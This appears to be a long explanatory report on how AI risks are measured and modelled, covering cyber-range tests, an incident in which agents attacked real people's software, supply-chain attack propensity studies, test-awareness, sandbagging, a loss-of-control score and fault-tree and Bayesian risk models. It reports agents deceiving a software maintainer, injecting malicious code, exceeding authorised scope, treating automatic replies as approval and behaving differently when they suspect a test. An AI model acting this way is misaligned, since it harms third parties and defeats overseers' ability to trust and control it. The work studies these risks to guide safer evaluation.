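Importance sampling can increase the effect of a judge's mistakes on the estimate. The altered copy gives ordinary answers less often than the original does, so each ordinary answer has a weight of about 1 or more. If the judge wrongly flags one ordinary answer among 500, it adds about 1/500 or more to the estimate. For a query whose true elicitation probability is one in 10,000, the estimate would then be at least about 20 times too high. A tester can catch this by reading the flagged answers with the largest weights.

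Harmful answers that the judge passes as safe are harder to catch. Judges often rely on the model's written reasoning to recognise deception, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions. Angell and colleagues add that a capable enough model could do harm in ways that no judge detects. In either case the estimate would be misleadingly low, as it would be if a model behaved differently whenever it recognised a test.

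Even a perfect estimate would give only the probability of an output, which is just one step towards a catastrophe. Suppose a developer correctly forecasts that its model will give 100 dangerous answers about pathogens in a year. The developer should expect one attack in 100 years if one in 10,000 of those answers reaches somebody able and willing to use it, but one attack every year if one in 100 does. Sampling from the model cannot show which rate is closer to the truth, because that depends on who reads the answers and what other obstacles they face.

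## Provoking failures in controlled tests

A tester can try to cause a failure where any damage is reversible, instead of waiting for one to turn up in a sample. For example, a developer who worries that an agent might delete customer records can give it a copy of the database and a task that would be easier with the records gone. If the agent deletes the copied records, the developer has learned about the hazard and only has to restore a file.

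A controlled test has to keep the cause of the failure while removing its consequences. If an agent deletes records only because it can tell they are a copy, the developer learns little about the danger to the originals. The test also has to stay contained. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and in the same month agents being tested at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked real people's software.

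Testers distinguish between capability (what a model can do with as much help as they can give it), propensity (what it tends to do without being asked) and uplift (how much more people can achieve with the model than without it). A model may be able to break into a network but never do so unless told to. It may also answer virology questions well but still not help a beginner complete a laboratory procedure. A model acting alone needs both capability and propensity to cause an accident, whereas misuse depends on the uplift it gives someone who wants to do harm.

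### What a model can do

AISI's hardest test of hacking ability is Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company with sensitive research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, gave it strong defences and did not deliberately include a route for an attack. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login, and must take control of the research systems. AISI published results for three OpenAI models in December 2026, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

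*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra will always succeed, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have a 5% chance of the same record. But even a model that sometimes fails could serve an attacker who can try again for $168.

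The conditions were easier than those of a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error let the models start further inside it than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the test may also have understated the danger, because AISI expects that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

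A success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in the original test. After other researchers gave it better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are therefore only weak evidence that it could never succeed.

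The missing upper bound matters less for misuse. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle rule out a danger if they were better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities. A developer has some advantages over attackers because it can retrain the model to be as dangerous as possible, but it loses them if someone steals the model. For a model acting on its own, testers would have to find every ability the model might use, and they can't know when they have found them all.

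Capability tests also go out of date quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Many developers' safety plans rely on weaker skills that should appear before the dangerous ones and serve as a warning. Barnett and Thiergart object that nothing guarantees a long enough gap between the two. On Zero Energy, one model never succeeded and the other two succeeded in every completed run, with no intermediate result.

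### What a model tends to do

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real people's software during a capability test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

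Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run out of 35 (3%). The remaining five models took no such actions in 44 runs, but by the rule of three their combined rate could be as high as about 7%. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, and some were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it left behind.

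AISI then built a simulation to measure this tendency safely. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, written by a model, in which an agent has already failed at a difficult hacking challenge and seems to have internet access by accident. The researchers ran each scenario five times. Another model simulated everything outside the agent, including websites and the people who answered its messages, so the agent's actions had no real effect.

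Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested whether it would carry out supply-chain attacks, which target software that the victim relies on instead of the victim directly. Nobody had asked the models for an attack, but Astra carried one out in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Some runs reached their limit while the agent was still preparing, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. But the scenarios were meant to provoke this behaviour, and OpenAI's safeguards were off, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this when customers use it.

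In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it completed the attack in 26 of 50 runs. Adding one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, reduced this to 4 of 49.

In those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. An automatic reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee for agents that ask for help assumed a mentor who answers the question. Asking often does not protect an agent that accepts an automatic reply as an answer.

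AISI repeated the test on eight models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) also examined what the models wrote in their reasoning when they stopped short of an attack.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
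| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both score zero, but the main reason for not attacking in GPT-5.5's written reasoning was that an attack would not work. A more capable model with the same tendencies might attack. These reasons are only a rough guide, because the written reasoning often included several and may not reflect what actually caused the models' behavior.

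Mythos 5 misbehaved much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulation, as it had on the live internet. This agreement is some evidence that the simulation measures something real, but AISI modelled the scenarios on the July incident, so it isn't an independent prediction.

OpenAI's own test ranked its two models in the opposite order. After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether models go beyond their authorised targets when a task is difficult or impossible. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Both results may be correct, since the two tests put the models in different situations and training may have fixed the problem in one situation but not the other. A developer who had run only one of the tests could have been wrong about which model was safer in the situations covered by the other.

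### What a model helps people to do

An uplift test compares people who have a model with people who don't. In a randomised laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 beginners attempted a series of biological tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and the others with only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was too hard for nearly everyone. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed it, compared with 6.6% of those without.

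If the groups were about the same size, four people succeeded with the models and five without them. The models gave no measurable advantage, but nine successes are too few to rule out a large one. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have nearly tripled a beginner's chances or cut them by more than three quarters. The trial would have needed about 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

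The result is still useful because written tests had made the danger seem closer. By the end of 2025, AISI had found that some models outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models that year with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices who wanted to make biological weapons. A beginner in a laboratory also needs manual skill and has to notice that something has gone wrong before he can ask about it, and knowledge tests may not measure these abilities.

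The trial provides little evidence about current models, which are more than a year newer. It also doesn't show what a determined attacker with more time and some training could do. Researchers can't responsibly let beginners attempt the dangerous procedure itself, so any such trial has to use safer tasks that require similar skills. Its results are informative only to the extent that those tasks resemble the dangerous procedure.

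It is even less clear how much models help human hackers. AISI did not measure this for the models in Zero Energy. A model that can carry out a whole attack alone might help a beginner enormously but mainly save an expert time.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that suspects it is in a test may behave worse or better than it otherwise would, depending on what it suspects. If it thinks the outside world is simulated, it may attack because it expects nobody to get hurt, and the test will overstate the danger. The test will understate the danger if the model behaves well because it thinks the testers are judging its conduct.

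Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the responses from its tools were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. This happened even though AISI had tried to make the simulation convincing by letting the model simulating the outside world go back and generate a better response when an agent spotted a mistake.

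Astra may therefore have carried out some of its attacks because it thought they were harmless. Souly and colleagues still find its behaviour worrying, partly because it sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its evidence for a simulation was also wrong. In one case it called a string fake for having 63 characters instead of 64, but the string had 64. The suspicion may have been an excuse for the attack instead of its cause, and the attack broke the task's rules either way.

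In July, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated when they were real. To test how firmly it held this view, Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the task from just before the attack, with simulated responses, and edited the model's notes to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. With an added note explicitly forbidding the attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

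A test that only asks a model what it would do, or whether an action is wrong, can therefore give false reassurance. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what models said and what they did depended on the wording of the question. When the testers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. The experiment also weakens the excuse that a model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was real, since a model that mistakes the real world for a simulation could do real damage.

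The possibility that the model's conduct was being tested came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but far more often in runs of Anthropic's newer models, which had much lower attack rates. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

Suppose a model detects 95% of tests and never misbehaves when it detects one, but misbehaves 30% of the time otherwise. It will misbehave in 1.5% of tests (5% × 30%), the same rate as a model that misbehaves 1.5% of the time whether or not it is being tested. In real use, the first model will misbehave 20 times as often as the second, provided it never mistakes real use for a test.

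Testers can search a model's reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but this may miss many cases. Mythos 5 raised the idea unprompted in 2% of cases, but when testers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of its conduct in 45%. The question may have suggested the answer in some of these cases. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had found in 2025 that models covertly broke rules less often when they recognised a test. OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness limits what its tests of Astra can show.

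A model might also hide an ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can try to bring out the hidden ability by training the model on correct answers. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only if someone has the correct answers, so it can't reveal a new kind of attack that no human knows about.

Making a test more realistic would reduce these problems, but it can also make the test more dangerous. AISI's runs in July used the real internet, which made the responses genuine but put real people at risk. The later simulation protected everyone outside the test, but it also gave the model a way to detect that it was being tested.

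### A score for loss of control

A single test covers only one part of the path to a catastrophe. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines many tests into one score, meant to warn people before an AI system escapes effective human control. The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 29 tasks covering 13 aspects of behaviour.

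| Factor | Aspects |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive (*M*) | Curiosity beyond the task; self-preservation; power-seeking; bias in favour of AI; telling users what they want to hear |
| Harm-enabling capability (*C*) | Acting autonomously; hacking; knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Monitoring evasion (*E*) | Awareness of its situation; hiding abilities; deception; persuasion; sabotage of monitoring |

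Each task gives a result between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues average the tasks for each aspect, then average the aspects for each factor, and multiply the three factors:

score = *M* × *C* × *E*.

A model with factors of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.096, the product of the three. If any factor were zero, the score would be zero too, reflecting the idea that a model needs a motive, the means and a way around its monitors all at once. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These scores allow comparisons between models, but a score of 0.17 does not mean a 17% chance of losing control.

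Averaging within each factor undermines the purpose of multiplying the factors. A model that always succeeds in sabotaging its monitors but scores zero on the other four kinds of evasion gets 0.2 for evasion, the same as a model that scores 0.2 on all five, although the first may be much more dangerous. Some of the tasks are also questionable measures of danger. One measure of curiosity is how often a model asks to clarify an ambiguous request, so asking more raises its risk score, even though asking is usually the safer choice for an agent that might do something irreversible.

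To check the score, Huang and colleagues simulated 400 cases, made up of 20 longer scenarios with 20 variations each. They counted a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful goal and a monitoring model, GPT-4.1, did not detect it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

That is a strong correlation, but 13 models are a small sample. The usual 95% interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the models belong to the same Qwen family, so the cases are not fully independent. When the researchers compared individual scenarios as well as models, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

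The check is also not fully independent. Huang and colleagues built each scenario by combining one aspect from each factor, so the score and the outcome partly measure the same things. In at least one published scenario, the agent had standing instructions to keep a hidden copy of dangerous code, so an agent that did this was following a harmful order rather than developing a harmful aim of its own.

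Nobody has yet validated the score against real outcomes, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They explain that a real loss of control might become fully visible only after it was too late to contain. Less severe incidents could provide a partial check. The 13 models did not include Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but scoring both would show whether Mythos 5 comes out higher, as it did in AISI's July runs.

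The separate parts of the score may be more useful than the total. For Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers used them to choose which tendencies to train against, and the failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. When they also told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect, the rate fell to 22%. These results come from the same 400 simulated cases, so whether the diagnosis would help in other scenarios is unknown.

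### What tests had shown before July 2026

AISI based its simulation on attacks that had already happened, and OpenAI built its test after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so both tests are partly a form of feedback. AISI's simulation did better than an incident record alone, because it found the behaviour in a new model before the public release. But it looked for one kind of failure, and Souly and colleagues consider it very unlikely that they found every kind that matters. AISI describes detecting failures that no earlier model has shown as an "urgent and open technical question".

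Tests from before that summer had shown some of the behaviors and capabilities involved. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which Apollo Research found that models deceived people and tried to get around oversight, and others in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail when its goals conflicted with its company's. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In February, Bengio and colleagues warned that models had become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests.

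AISI's review of two years of testing, published in December 2025, was more reassuring. It found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only under tightly controlled conditions. According to Computer Weekly, none of the models showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. None of these earlier results included an estimate of how often an agent with an open internet connection would attack strangers when stuck on a hard task.

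After the incident, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" to him because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the filters. He was writing with hindsight, but his argument used only facts about the set-up that AISI knew beforehand. AISI says it did not anticipate the extent and severity of what the agents did. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

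## Building risk models from causes to harm

A controlled test can show how often an agent takes a dangerous step, such as trying to delete a company's records. Whether that step causes a disaster depends on what happens next. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the nuclear industry's method, estimates the chance of the whole accident from the chances of smaller events that analysts can measure.

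### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with an accident and works backward to its possible causes. An event tree starts with a first failure and works forward to its possible outcomes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale study to use both.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its customer database and fears permanently losing the records. It has three safeguards. A permission check blocks unapproved deletions, a monitoring model pauses the agent if it does something suspicious, and a backup lets staff restore what the agent deletes.

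The analyst puts the permanent loss at the top of the fault tree. It can happen only if the agent wrongly sends a delete command and all three safeguards fail, so the analyst joins these events with an AND gate and, if they are independent, multiplies their probabilities. The analyst then asks why the agent would send such a command. It might misunderstand an instruction, obey a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or treat the records as an obstacle to its task. Any one of these is enough, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate. For rare events, the analyst can add the probabilities. If the three causes produce 60, 30 and 10 wrong commands per million tasks, the total is 100 per million.

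The event tree starts with the wrong command. If the agent carries out a million tasks a year, it sends 100 such commands. Suppose each safeguard fails one time in 100, independently of the others.

| After the wrong command | Outcome | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|
| The permission check blocks it | Nothing happens | 99 a year |
| The check fails, but the monitor pauses the agent in time | Near miss | About one a year |
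| The check and the monitor fail, but the backup works | A day's work lost | About once in 100 years |
| All three safeguards fail | Records lost permanently | Once in 10,000 years |

The company can test each safeguard separately, as plant operators do, and compare the upper rows with its own logs. If it sees ten near misses a year instead of the predicted one, something in the tree is wrong, and the company can find the error before it loses any records.

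### When safeguards fail together

The figure of once in 10,000 years assumes that the safeguards fail independently, so that all three fail on one command in a million. But an agent that found an administrator's password could approve its own command, switch off the monitor and delete the backup. This is plausible because OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a shared service in July.

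Suppose each safeguard still fails once in 100, but 5% of those failures come from a common cause that disables all three. The common cause then occurs on 0.05 × 0.01 of commands, or five in 10,000. Independent failures of all three add 0.0095³, which is less than one in a million. The total chance that all three fail is therefore still about five in 10,000, some 500 times higher than before. The company should expect to lose its records once in 20 years instead of once in 10,000 years.

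To detect the common cause, the company would have to test all three safeguards together. By the rule of three, it could rule out a rate of five total failures in 10,000 tests only after running 6,000 tests without one.

The calculation also changes which improvements are worth making. If the company makes the independent failures of all three safeguards ten times rarer but ignores the password, the chance of losing everything stays at about five in 10,000. Putting the backup under a separate password instead cuts it to about six in a million. Fault trees are good at revealing such priorities if the analyst thinks to check what the safeguards have in common. Published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook this kind of dependence, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025).

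### Looking for unsafe control actions

Analysts use fault trees to find failures, but an accident can also happen when every part does what its designers intended. Nancy Leveson developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to identify how such accidents could happen. STPA treats a system as a set of controllers, which may be people, organisations or programs. Each controller gives instructions to something and receives information back from it. STPA doesn't assign probabilities.

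*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes four stages. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure. Third, they identify how each control action could become unsafe. Finally, they work out what could lead a controller to act that way, such as missing information or a wrong belief about the system.

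In the database example, a human supervisor controls the agent by approving deletions and by pausing it.

| How a control action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it | The supervisor does not pause the agent after an alert |
| The controller takes it when it is dangerous | The supervisor approves a deletion that the agent described as routine tidying |
| The timing or order is wrong | The supervisor pauses the agent after the deletion has finished |
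| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The supervisor lifts the pause before anyone knows what went wrong |

None of these requires a fault in the software. The supervisor may pause the agent too late because it can delete a table in less time than he needs to read the alert. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes errors of timing and duration as particularly hard to overcome, because AI systems can act so much faster than the people controlling them. The remedy is a constraint on the system, such as a 24-hour delay before any deletion takes effect, rather than a more attentive supervisor.

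*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to frontier models. It sets two constraints for cases where a model might become too capable or autonomous for its safeguards. The safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If they don't, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover.

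The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before the attacks during AISI's tests. The attacks involved the kind of mismatch that the second constraint covers, because AISI had kept allowing open internet access as models became more capable. This counts in the method's favour, though a constraint so general would fit many incidents. Someone would still have had to work out how to detect the mismatch.

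STPA doesn't assign probabilities, so analysts can't use it to decide which of a long list of unsafe actions to deal with first, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) recommends STPA for harms that arise through feedback and unexpected interactions, and traditional techniques for harms that follow a direct path. Chin classifies the misuse of a model to make a biological weapon as direct.

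### Estimating in bands

The traditional techniques need some adjustment for AI because a neural network doesn't divide into parts with their own failure rates. For a power grid, an engineer can look up how often generators, transformers and breakers fail, and combine the rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adds that an AI system may develop a way to fail that wasn't in the diagram. It compares the task to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

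The framework starts with aspects of the system instead of components, such as its capabilities, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. For each aspect, assessors consider how the system could do harm by being good at something and by being bad at it. A model good at chemistry might help a poisoner, while one bad at it might recommend a fatal dose to a patient. Assessors trace paths forward from the system to society and backward from possible harms to the system, because each search may find paths the other misses.

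Assessors then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, because the data cannot support exact figures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) suggests calculating likelihood by multiplying the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm.

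Probability bands make the uncertainty visible, but multiplying them increases it. Suppose there is a 10% to 100% chance that the capability exists, a 1% to 10% chance that it is then misused, and a 0.1% to 1% chance that the misuse causes harm. The overall chance of harm is then between one in a million and one in 1,000. If a regulator's limit were one in 100,000, the assessment could not show whether the system met it. It might still show that this risk deserves more attention than one whose whole band lies below one in a million.

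### A ransomware attack, step by step

Murray and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that specialises in managing AI risk. Their method produces a distribution of annual damage instead of a band. It has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into factors that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who get no significant help from AI.
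4. Choose tests of AI ability that bear on each factor.
5. Ask experts how the factor would change if attackers had a model with a given test result.
6. Combine the estimates into a total.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They studied one scenario, ransomware against small companies, with both human and simulated experts. The attackers in this scenario are skilled criminals, the middle level on a five-level scale from hobbyists to the most capable governments. They get in through a flaw in internet-facing software, then demand money to unlock the victim's files and to keep stolen data private.

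The expected damage per year is the number of criminal groups × the attempts each makes per year × the chance that an attempt succeeds × the damage from a success. An attempt must pass every step to succeed, and the experts estimate each step's probability assuming the previous one succeeded. For example, if four steps have invented probabilities of 50%, 60%, 50% and 20%, an attempt succeeds 3% of the time. Suppose AI raises the last probability to 30% and increases the other factors somewhat.

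| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 40 | 60 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3% | 4.5% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $12 million | About $36 million |

The damage triples even though no factor rises by more than 50%. A test that measured only how well a model breaks into networks would miss much of the increase. Touzet and colleagues therefore insist that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output.

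Some steps can succeed in more than one way. If attackers have two independent ways into a network, each with a 30% chance of working, and can try both, they get in 51% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). If trying one rules out the other, their chance stays at 30%. Murray and colleagues therefore use a separate "CHOICE" gate for alternatives that exclude each other.

The link to AI comes from two sets of 40 tasks each. Cybench contains hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains real software flaws. Experts consider the hardest task that an imagined model can solve and estimate what the factor would be if attackers had that model. Once they have done this for several tasks, an analyst can use a new model's test results to look up the matching estimate.

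Each expert gives a most likely value and a plausible range, because multiplying best guesses alone can give a misleading total. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. If the most likely damage is $200,000 but the range runs from $100,000 to $1.5 million, the mean is $400,000, twice the best guess. A computer draws a random value for every factor, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to show the distribution of possible totals.

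In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher when attackers had the best models of October 2025 than when they had no help from AI. The increases came from different factors in different scenarios, so no single safeguard would have dealt with all of them.

These results depend heavily on who supplied the inputs. Human experts estimated AI's effect only for the ransomware scenario, while the researchers used a language model playing five imaginary experts to estimate it for all the scenarios. For ransomware, the human estimates implied a much larger increase in damage than the language model's did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The comparisons between factors may be more reliable, but nobody has checked them against later attacks.

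### Bayesian networks and thresholds

SaferAI stores each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows lead from each event to the events whose probability it affects. An analyst can represent a common cause as one event with arrows to everything it could disable. New evidence changes the probabilities throughout the network.

In the database example, the stolen password has arrows to all three safeguards. Suppose the company discovers that the permission check and the monitor have both failed on the same command. Two independent failures would be a rare coincidence, so a stolen password is the more likely explanation. With the figures used above, the chance that the backup has failed too rises from 1% to about 85%. If staff assumed the failures were independent, they would still put that chance at 1% and might waste an hour before checking the backup.

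*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to set thresholds and works through phishing as an example. AI companies usually define their thresholds by capability, such as whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, and people can disagree about what counts as meaningful. A network would let a company or regulator state the threshold as a probability of harm and decide beforehand what happens when a model crosses it.

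Suppose a company must pause a release if the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage exceeds 5%. Analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new model can run such an attack. They put the yearly risk at 10% if it can and 1% if it can't, which gives 2.8% overall. The model then passes a hacking test that 90% of capable models would pass, but only 10% of others. The chance that it is capable rises to 69% and the yearly risk to 7.2%, so the company has to pause the release.

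The calculation's accuracy depends on the 10% and 1% figures, which the hacking test did not check. An ordinary Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't show defenders responding to attackers who then change their methods. The number of probabilities it needs can grow quickly. An event that depends on ten others, each of which either happens or doesn't, may need 1,024 separate probabilities.

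### Imagining that the disaster has happened

In a pre-mortem, participants assume that a disaster has already happened and ask how it came about. They don't need to estimate probabilities. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique for project teams, whose members may find it easier to explain a failure than to suggest that their plan might fail.

In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem of a hypothetical major terrorist attack that used AI. It defined a major attack as one causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette that the model involved would probably be either open-weight or a closed model with poor safeguards. A developer that controls access to its model can screen requests, check answers and ban suspicious users, but it loses these controls once anyone can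 download the model.

Casper says removing an open model's safeguards by retraining it costs at most a few thousand dollars, and Hugging Face hosts about 15,000 models that people have altered this way. He estimates that open models trail closed ones by about six months, so he expects an open model to match the hacking skills of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas, a prediction outsiders can check.

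This analysis shows where safeguards are weakest without estimating how likely an attack is. A government could use it to decide what to prepare for, but not to compare the risk with that of an ordinary pandemic. It also covers only one kind of disaster. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were not helping terrorists, so a pre-mortem of a terrorist attack would not have led anyone to consider them.

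### Carlsmith's chain of premises

The same kind of decomposition can take the form of an argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith breaks one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% |
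| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems that people use seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control of its future | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

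The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest increases in several of the probabilities can produce a change of that size. Raising each of the first five by 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46%, would double the product.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that this format tends to give too low an answer, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 forecast by the journalist Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, or roughly 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. If Trump survived the first few stages, the assumptions that had made him look weak were probably wrong, so his chances at the later stages should have been much higher than 50%.

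People also hesitate to give any premise a probability close to 100%, and the effect of that caution compounds with each premise. If six premises each have a 90% probability, the conclusion has a 53% chance of being true, but an analyst who gives each one 70% gets 12%. The conclusion may also come true by a route that the chain leaves out.

Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, which solves the first problem if he has adjusted them enough. To check the format, he has also tried versions of the argument with fewer premises and versions that list what would have to go right. Listing what would have to go right can push the estimate the other way, toward higher risk. If avoiding catastrophe takes three successes and each has an 80% chance, catastrophe seems almost as likely as not. If the two formats give an analyst very different answers, at least one of his numbers doesn't reflect what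 he believes.

### What the models leave out

The 2026 report by Jackson and colleagues draws on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how well such models work for AI. One of their concerns was that models might miss scenarios. If a model covers only some of the ways harm can occur, its total is a lower bound on the risk. That may be enough to decide which safeguard to improve, but a claim that a system is safe requires an upper bound.

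SaferAI's work shows how easily a risk model can leave out a scenario. Combining its example categories of attacker, target and method gives 560 possibilities, from which the researchers chose a small set, partly based on which attacks had been common. All nine scenarios they modelled begin with a human attacker. They acknowledged that an AI agent might become a new kind of attacker, but thought such novel scenarios were probably a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The researchers may still have been right about the share of total damage, since ordinary cybercrime costs so much, but nobody could have used their model to foresee the breach.

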